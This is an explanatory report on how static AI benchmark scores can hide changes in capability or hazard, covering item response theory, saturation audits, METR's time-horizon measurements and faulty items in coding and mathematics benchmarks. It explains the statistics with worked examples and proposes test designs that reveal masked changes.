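# How static benchmark scores can hide changes in AI capability or hazard, and test designs that reveal them

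## What a benchmark score averages, and how it can hide a change

An AI benchmark is a standard set of test cases that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The cases may be exam questions, programming problems, tasks on a mock website or requests for dangerous information. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and regulators rely on them when deciding what to deploy or permit. Most of these readers see one number per benchmark, an average that can stay level while the results behind it change considerably.

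Each test case, called an item, is a question, task or prompt with a rule for scoring the answer. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls one attempt at an item a trial. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The results form a table with one row per system, one column per item and a result in every cell. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Data* calls this table the response matrix and lists the sizes of many real ones. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the table has 48 systems and 12,257 items. For SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix a reported fault in real software, it has 134 systems and 500 items. For CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, it has 8 systems and 40 items,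 so solving one more or one fewer item changes a system's score by 2.5 percentage points. In tests where the system acts through tools, a row represents a model together with the software that runs it, not the model alone.

A static benchmark is a set of items that evaluators give unchanged to successive systems, and a system's score is usually its average result across those items. Most existing benchmarks are static. Their great advantage is that two versions of a system tested a year apart face the same questions.

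Readers want to use a benchmark score to judge a system's capability or hazard beyond the test items themselves. Capability means how well the system performs over the whole range of cases that the test stands for. Hazard means the harm the system could cause or enable in use, which depends on what it can do, how often it does it, how severe the result is and how much people use it. A masked change is a real change in capability or hazard that moves the reported score by no more than chance alone could.

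### Two kinds of accuracy

An evaluator who reports "85% correct" may mean that the system solved 85% of these particular items, or that it would solve about 85% of all items of this sort. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally separate the two meanings in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

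The distinction changes the score's margin of error. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, the margin is wider for generalized accuracy because it has to account for the other items the benchmark's designers could have chosen. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on those questions, but the data did not show that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

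A wider margin allows for luck in which items were drawn, but not for the omission of a whole kind of task, and many benchmarks offer little protection against that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, treating each benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% took their items entirely from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling, which gives some assurance that the items are representative, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

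Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models have trouble with larger numbers, but a benchmark built from AIME problems contains almost none. Suppose a new version of a model becomes much worse, or much better, at arithmetic with large numbers. Its accuracy on the benchmark would stay the same, even though its accuracy on mathematical problems in general had changed. Adding a thousand more AIME problems would not reveal the change. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter *Validity* explains that more items and better estimators reduce the error in measuring performance on the benchmark's own kind of item, but don't show whether that performance carries over to anything else.

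### The score as a weighted sum

It helps to sort the items into groups. A stratum (plural: strata) is a group of items that the evaluator defines in advance by a shared property such as topic, difficulty or length. If p₁ is the share of items the system solves in the first stratum, and w₁ is that stratum's share of all items on the test, then the score S over k strata is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

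The items are fixed, so the weights are fixed too, and a change in the score can come only from changes inside the strata:

ΔS = w₁Δp₁ + w₂Δp₂ + … + wₖΔpₖ

Real use has its own mix of tasks. Write u₁ for the share of real use that falls in the first stratum, and so on. True success in use, U, is the same sum with the u's in place of the w's. Subtracting one change from the other gives the part of a real change that the score misses:

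ΔU − ΔS = (u₁ − w₁)Δp₁ + (u₂ − w₂)Δp₂ + … + (uₖ − wₖ)Δpₖ

This difference is zero if the test has the same mix of strata as real use. It is also zero if every stratum changes by the same amount, since both sets of weights add up to one. The benchmark can therefore misstate the change only when its mix differs from real use and some strata change more than others.

Take a test with 900 short tasks and 100 long ones, and two versions of a system.

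| | Short tasks (900) | Long tasks (100) | Score on the test | Success if half of real use is long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% (810 solved) | 40% (40 solved) | 85% | 65% |
| Version B | 86% (774 solved) | 76% (76 solved) | 85% | 81% |
| Change | −4 points | +36 points | 0 | +16 points |

Both versions solve 850 of the 1,000 tasks. The short tasks contribute 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 points to the change in the score and the long tasks contribute 0.1 × 36 = +3.6, so the score stays the same. Yet the two versions get different results on at least 72 tasks, with at least 36 solved only by version A and at least 36 solved only by version B. For a user who spends half the time on long tasks, success rises from 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% to 0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 76 = 81%. The formula for the missed part gives the same 16-point rise: (0.5 − 0.9) × (−4) + (0.5 − 0.1) × 36 = 1.6 + 14.4 = 16.

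Whether version B is better depends on the user's mix of tasks. For a user whose tasks are 95% short, switching to version B lowers the success rate from 87.5% to 85.5%. The two versions tie on the test only because exactly 90% of its tasks are short, and a reader can't tell this from the average score.

Chance error does not explain the pattern. The simple estimate of a score's standard error is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items, which here is about 1.1 points. If an evaluator treats the two runs as independent samples, the gap between two such scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so noise alone could hide a real, uniform change of one or two points on this test. On the long tasks, the gap is 36 points, with a standard error of about 6.5. A reader who saw the results separately would notice that improvement at once, even with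 only 100 long tasks.

In the example, someone had already labelled the tasks as short or long, but often nobody has labelled tasks by the difference that matters. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for releasing results item by item, and they examined 1,000 items from an older test of simple deduction. A typical item states which animals are afraid of which, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily fears. The items fell into three clusters according to which ones the same models tended to solve, and the animal in the correct answer explained the clusters. Part of the score therefore reflected a model's leaning towards certain answers, such as "wolf", rather than deduction. A new version of a model with a different leaning could gain in one cluster, lose in another and finish with the same total.

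Tasks with the same average score can also differ in how consistent the results are. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. A multilevel statistical model separated variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. Results on the table problems varied more between questions but less between repeated attempts. On the logic problems, more of the failures occurred on some attempts at a question but not others. This difference matters to someone who relies on a system to do the same job every day.

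### Ability and difficulty

Psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing, has a compact way to describe what lies behind a row of results. The simplest item response model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places systems and items on one scale. A system's position is its ability, θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, b. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

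P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A system has a 50% chance of success on an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. If the system gains one unit of ability, its chance on that item rises to 73%. On an item four units below its original ability, the same gain raises its chance only from 98% to 99%. The score on a test full of easy items therefore barely changes. A benchmark saturates through this loss of sensitivity to ability, which testers call a loss of item information.

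Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter *Models* proves that if the Rasch model holds, averaging a system's whole row of results into one score loses no information about its ability, because knowing which items it solved adds nothing to knowing how many. The Rasch model does not hold when one system beats another on some items and trails it on others, as a system strong in mathematics and weak in coding would.

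Under the Rasch model, one system's odds of success divided by another's are the same on every item. Versions A and B do not meet this condition. Version B's odds are about 0.7 times version A's on the short tasks and about 4.8 times version A's on the long tasks. If a single ability figure could describe each version, both ratios would be on the same side of 1. Both versions do average 85%, but this does not mean that they have equal ability.

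A single scale is still a useful approximation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual items. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the resulting ranking of models broadly matched users' experience. They acknowledge that no single number captures a model's capabilities. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence of specialisation. A summary that works well across 38 benchmarks can still hide a specific gain or loss in the system someone is about to deploy.

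### What can change under a flat score

A benchmark score can hide an increase in capability. Version B is a clear improvement for anyone with many long tasks. A score can also hide a gain when a new skill lies outside the test, or when a system improves mainly on items that its predecessor already solved.

Capability can also go down, as it does for the user with 95% short tasks. Less obviously, a system whose training data included the test items may keep its score on them while its performance on new problems declines.

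Hazard can rise or fall without changing the score, whether the score comes from a safety test or an ordinary one. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on validity describes safety tests that consist only of hostile prompts in English and leave out other languages, manipulation over several turns and attempts to override the developer's instructions. Those strata have zero weight in the weighted sum, so a system may become far easier to misuse through them without losing a point. Hazard can also grow while the share of harmful answers stays the same, if those few answers become more competent or the number of users multiplies.

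RealToxicityPrompts is one of the most widely used tests of whether a model produces toxic text. Jiang and colleagues note that by 2023 it could no longer differentiate between several versions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, yet safety researchers went on using it beyond 2024. Equal scores on this test were poor evidence that the versions were equally safe, though the versions may not have differed in how much harm they could do.

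### A score that moves while the system stands still

A score can also change when the system has not. The Stanford AIMS Lab's collection of 84 benchmarks comes in 120 variants, largely because the same items can have different scoring rules or prompts. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has a "complete" and an "instruct" form, and the lab notes that the same model gets different scores on the two because the form of the prompt changes which skill the test measures. Other benchmarks have both a pass-or-fail version and a version with partial credit. An evaluator who switches versions between two tests of the same model will record a rise or fall even if the model is unchanged.

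The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to keep the scoring criteria and the grader the same in every comparison, but it is less strict about prompts. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its capability. Better prompting can then raise a model's score even though its parameters have not changed.

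Its guide also warns that a provider may degrade a model's results by running it at reduced numerical precision, with faulty software, or with the wrong template around the user's message. The effects are difficult to detect from total scores. Whether the system has changed depends on whether "the system" means the trained model, which is the same, or the service as a whole, which gives customers worse answers.

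Both errors can occur together. If a new version of a model performs three points worse, but the evaluator has also switched to a more lenient grader that adds three points, the published score stays the same and hides the decline.

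## How a fixed test loses informative items as systems improve

If a system solves an item on 99 attempts out of 100, an evaluator who runs the item once more learns almost nothing about the system's ability. An item that the system nearly always fails is just as uninformative. The evaluator learns most from items that could go either way. In the Rasch model, where p is the chance of success, the information from one item is

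I = p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 50%, when the item's difficulty equals the system's ability. It is 0.09 at p = 90% and about 0.01 at p = 99%, so it takes about 25 items at 99% to match one item at 50%. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the sum:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

Real items differ in ways that the Rasch model leaves out. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a model with three more properties per item: how sharply the chance of success rises with ability (a), the chance that a weak system guesses right (c), and the highest chance of success that even an excellent system reaches (d). The information then becomes

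I = a²(p − c)²(d − p)² / [(d − c)² p(1 − p)]

With a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, this is p(1 − p) again. Lucky guesses reduce the information an item provides. If an item has four options, so c is 25%, and its difficulty matches the system's ability, it provides 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25.

### A test of 100 items

Suppose a test has 60 easy items at difficulty −2, 30 medium items at difficulty 0 and 10 hard items at difficulty 3. Under the Rasch model, systems of rising ability would produce these results:

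| Ability | Expected score | Total information | Standard error of ability | Share of information from the 10 hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 14.3 | 0.26 | 3% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 9.7 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 6.2 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 4.3 | 0.48 | 59% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 2.6 | 0.61 | 74% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.3 | 0.88 | 81% |

At ability 3, for example, the system has a 99.3% chance of answering each easy item correctly, 95.3% for each medium item and 50% for each hard item. The three groups contribute 0.4, 1.4 and 2.5 units of information, so the hard items, a tenth of the test, provide more than half of the total. At ability 5, a single hard item provides nearly twice as much information as all 60 easy items together.

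Each row is one unit of ability above the last, but the gains in score keep shrinking, from 12 points for the first unit to about 2 for the fifth. In this model, the slope of the expected score is the total information divided by the number of items, so the score's sensitivity to improvement falls in proportion to the test's information.

Chance variation in the score shrinks too, but not fast enough to compensate. The standard error of the score is 3.8 points at ability 0 and 1.1 points at ability 5, where the outcome on nearly every item is almost certain. The scores of systems at abilities 0 and 1 differ by 2.4 standard errors of the difference, which an evaluator would normally notice. Between abilities 4 and 5, the difference is slightly less than one standard error. The improvement from 4 to 5 is therefore a masked change, even though every item works properly and no losses offset the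 gains. Repeating the test would not alert the evaluator to the problem, because a system near the ceiling gets almost the same score each time.

New items improve precision most when their difficulty is close to the system's ability. Ten new items at difficulty 5 would cut the standard error at ability 5 from 0.88 to 0.51. An evaluator who kept the old mix of easy, medium and hard items would need to add about 190 items to get the same precision.

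A perfect score is the extreme case. A system at ability 5 has a 22% chance of solving all 100 items, and a system at ability 7 has an 81% chance. An evaluator who sees a perfect score can put a rough lower limit on the system's ability but not an upper limit.

### Where the information sits in real benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues estimated the properties of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using the answers of 12 language models. Item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. In the Rasch model, a system two units above an item's difficulty solves it 88% of the time, and the item provides 0.10 units of information. This conversion is rough because the researchers fitted a richer model, but it suggests that the best models of 2024 were already past the informative range of most of these items.

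Zhou and colleagues also ranked the strong models using only the 1,000 most informative items. They compared this ranking with one based on human votes using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.90 with the selected items and 0.24 with the full set. When they instead chose the items that separated models most sharply in general, the strong models' scores hardly differed, because those items separated weak models from strong ones. The comparison included at most eight strong models, and votes reflect people's preferences as well as model ability. Still, it shows that a small part of a large benchmark can provide most of the information that distinguishes the leading models.

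Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build this idea into an economic model of how benchmarks wear out. A system's score is its true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise, and the noise is divided by the benchmark's validity, B. In the notation used here, with θ as the ability of the best current systems,

B = w₁φ(b₁ − θ)(1 − z₁) + … + wₙφ(bₙ − θ)(1 − zₙ)

Each item has a weight w, a difficulty b and a degree of exposure z, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises if developers or models have already seen the item or trained for its format. The function φ has a single peak where difficulty equals ability. As systems improve, easy items move away from the peak and contribute less, so more of the remaining signal comes from harder ones. Esposito and Zhang's equations support the claim that the signal concentrates in items near the ability of the best systems. Their own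 description, that it concentrates in the hardest items, is too broad because an item that every system fails does not help distinguish between them. In the 100-item example, the hardest items carry only 3% of the information at ability 0 and dominate only after the system's ability has passed the difficulty of the other items.

The concentration follows mathematically from the assumed shape of φ. The assumption is reasonable, since p(1 − p) has that shape, but Esposito and Zhang do not measure φ or B for any benchmark. They also assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. Their original data are on pay at micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, they found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for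 the easiest quarter. This is evidence that expert labour is scarce, but it does not show how much information the experts' items provide or how many a benchmark needs.

Another problem is that the model makes scores noisier as a benchmark wears out. In the 100-item example, scores become steadier, while uncertainty about the ability behind them grows. A regulator who checked only whether repeated scores agreed would therefore miss the kind of wear that concerns Esposito and Zhang.

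### How many benchmarks have saturated

The largest direct study of saturation comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They collected the five best scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks and asked whether the gap between first and fifth place was large compared with its likely error. For a score s on a test with n items, they estimated the standard error as

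SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = √n

They then divided the gap by the combined error of the two scores and converted the ratio R into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the leading systems become indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. At 0.7, the gap between first and fifth place is only about 0.6 of a standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

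That count depends heavily on n_eff, the effective sample size. The usual standard error formula uses the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, so a benchmark of 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. They did this because the benchmarks in their collection range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. There are good reasons to treat a benchmark as smaller than its item count, such as near-duplicate questions, but none of them justifies using the square root specifically.

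On a benchmark with 10,000 items where the best system scores 90% and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is 0.82 (high) with n_eff = √n, practically zero with n_eff = n, and 0.998 (very high) if n_eff is 1 for every benchmark. When the researchers tried both alternatives to √n on their own data, only 14 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category with n_eff = 1, and only 11 did with n_eff = n. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends on the choice of n_eff, which is a convention.

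Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated, although the simple comparison is weak evidence. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that also included popularity, format and other properties, age and size had the most consistent associations with the index. Part of the association with size comes from the formula, because having more items reduces the standard error and so lowers the index for the same scores. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study provides little evidence about whether secrecy helps.

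A second audit, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ranks 158 benchmarks using results that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room remains above current scores, and how many capable models have a published score on it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came first. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, came 113th. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came 140th, with an average score of about 92%, weighted towards stronger models.

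The two indices measure different things. The 2025 AIME exam ranked 16th in the health index even though its weighted average was about 89%, partly because 61 of the models had a reported score on it. Zhu and colleagues count two models as separate if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores, whatever the sampling error. By that measure HumanEval separated every pair of models, but only four models in the collection had a score on it. A benchmark can rank well because developers still use it, or count models as separate when another sample of items might reverse their order.

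### Ties below the ceiling, and real mastery

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. A benchmark has stagnated when an evaluator can't reliably tell the best systems apart. It has saturated when their scores are also close to the highest the test allows. Stagnation can happen at scores of 30% as easily as at 95%. For example, all the leading systems may lack the same skill, or defects in the items may stop them from scoring higher. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again if a new kind of system scores clearly higher than the others.

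The saturation index can't distinguish a benchmark that has become too easy from one on which the top systems have similarly low scores. It measures only the gap between the top scores, and the researchers use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. Suppose the five best systems on a 400-item benchmark all score between 30% and 31%. The index is 0.995, well within the "very high" category, although the systems fail more than two-thirds of the items. Readers should therefore check the scores themselves before concluding that a benchmark has become too easy.

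Even true saturation can be a good sign. If the items represent the skill well and the skill has a natural limit, top scores near 100% may mean that systems have mastered it. For example, a test of adding two-digit numbers should saturate, and a harder test of the same skill would serve no purpose. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as a problem when the leading systems still differ in ways that matter to users, such as how reliably they handle unfamiliar inputs, but their scores no longer reflect the difference.

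### METR's time horizon

The clearest recent case of a test running out of hard items comes from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems complete tasks on their own. METR reports a time horizon instead of a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

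To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The formula is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of item difficulty. The horizon is the t at which p is 50%, or 2^(α/β). It has no built-in maximum, so in principle it can keep rising after a percentage score would have reached 100%. But an evaluator can estimate it well only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon.

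By the end of 2025, METR had too few long tasks in its test suite. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR describes expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table below shows the time horizon estimates for four models before and after the change, with the upper limit of each confidence interval as a multiple of the estimate.

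| Model | Horizon, 170 tasks | Upper limit ÷ estimate | Horizon, 228 tasks | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1.7 | 60 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 min | 1.8 | 121 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 2.0 | 214 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 4.4 | 320 min | 2.3 |

On the old suite, the upper limit moved further above the estimate as models improved, reaching more than 21 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The longer tasks brought that limit down to about 12 hours. They also changed the estimates for models that had not changed, most noticeably GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

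A test can have very few tasks near a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's data had only 14 tasks in that range. A reply to the essay argues that the evidence for rapid progress does not depend on those few tasks, because it includes six years of earlier models and similar trends on other data. Both can be right, since a long trend can be convincing even when its latest point is very uncertain.

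Repeated attempts do not make up for a shortage of tasks. METR runs each model six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For most tasks in that range, the last five attempts therefore repeated the first result. The results also show that human time is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model, since GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

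Just over three months after METR released the enlarged suite in January 2026, a model again reached the limit of what the suite could reliably measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR could put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but couldn't say with any confidence how much more. Such a result is useful for judging whether a model can handle a full day's work, but of little use for ruling out that it can handle a week's work, because the suite has too few tasks that such a model would fail.

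The times for the longest tasks are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Errors in task times flatten the fitted curve, because some tasks that METR counts as long are really short, and vice versa. For a model that succeeds on most of the suite, the flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task time, which makes the horizon look longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tentatively estimates that correcting for this would lower the horizons of the strongest models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Horizon estimates near the ceiling may therefore be too high as well as less precise.

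Even well within METR's range, equal multiples of human time do not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly on the logarithmic scale elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that the growth rate of horizons does not directly measure how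 fast ability is growing.

METR extended its tests again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on work that could speed up AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

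The older tasks had clear success criteria that a program could check, so they offered little evidence about this kind of judgement. Longer coding tasks alone would have let METR measure further progress in coding, but would not have shown how much worse the same models were at designing an evaluation.

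## How faulty items hold a score down

Some items that the best systems fail are faulty rather than hard. The answer key may be wrong, the question may leave out something the solver needs, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer because of its format. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe a question from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The correct answer is seven dollars. The scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places.

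Let e be the share of items that always fail correct work (not the constant e in the Rasch formula), and let p be the share of the sound items that a system solves. The score is then

S = (1 − e)p

However good the system becomes, its score can't rise above 1 − e, which is a false ceiling. The system fails a share 1 − (1 − e)p of all items, so

share of failures due to faults = e / (1 − (1 − e)p)

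On a test of 1,000 items with e at 10%, this gives:

| Sound items solved (p) | Score | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Share of failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | about 1 | 100 | 99% |

When p goes from 90% to 99%, failures on sound items fall tenfold, but the score rises only from 81% to 89%. A test without faults would have shown a rise of nine points, so the faults remove only about one point from the gain. They mostly hide the improvement in reliability, because the failure rate appears to fall from 19% to 11% when on sound items it falls from 10% to 1%. Another tenfold drop in failures on sound items adds 0.8 points, less than the score's standard error by the usual formula. A reader who saw scores level off just below 90% might conclude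 that progress had stalled, or that the last tenth of the test was very hard.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The system receives the report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug, and writes a change to the code. A program then runs tests that the system has not seen, many of which the developers wrote to check their own fix. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older set and keeping 500 that seemed fair.

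OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second check. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It ran its o3 model 64 times and audited the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

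They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One such problem came from a fix for three bug reports. The description covers only one of the reports, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

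The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model, o3, often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so their tests are unlikely to reject all correct work. Some of those tests may still accept wrong work, which an audit of failures would not find.

If every system failed all 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean that the share of the other 418 problems solved had risen from 90% to 97%, cutting failures by more than two-thirds. But systems do pass some of the faulty problems. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. A system that scored 80.9% and solved 31 faulty problems would have solved only 89% of the others. The size of the hidden gain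 therefore depends on how many faulty problems each system solves, as well as on how many there are.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

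- AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before consulting the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither would have caught faults that the filter missed.

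OpenAI has a stake in these findings because it competes on both benchmarks and can use their faults to excuse a model's failures. But the findings also went against its own selection of problems in the first case and its own advice in the second. The company also uses such results when it applies its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Scores held down by faulty items could therefore make a model look less capable, and safer to release, than it is.

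### Items that accept wrong work

Some of the broken SWE-bench Pro tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, but among the engineers it was the most common label for 9.4%. If a share f of items accepts any answer, the score becomes

S = (1 − e − f)p + f

With e and f both at 10%, a system that solves 20% of the sound items scores 26%, and one that solves 90% scores 82%. A system that solves 50% gets the correct score because the two kinds of fault cancel, but each point of real improvement raises the score by only 0.8 points. An evaluator who repaired only the tests that reject correct work would leave the scores too high.

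Safety tests can have this fault too. Truong and colleagues give an example from AIR-Bench, which uses harmful requests to test whether models follow safety rules. One prompt is a slang request for a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) who runs a technology company. It is meant to test whether a model will produce a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. A new version of a model that understood the slang could lose a point without being any more willing to stereotype people.

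### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that the best result in a single run was 29%, and that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch treated the remaining problems as evidence of what models could not yet do.

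In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

About 58% of the original problems had therefore needed no correction, almost the same as the share that models had solved by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because models can fail sound problems and can sometimes match a wrong answer in the key. But Epoch's correction did raise scores "across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. If every error had caused a correct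 answer to be marked wrong, a model that solved 87% of the sound problems in the easier tiers would have scored only about 50% on the old version.

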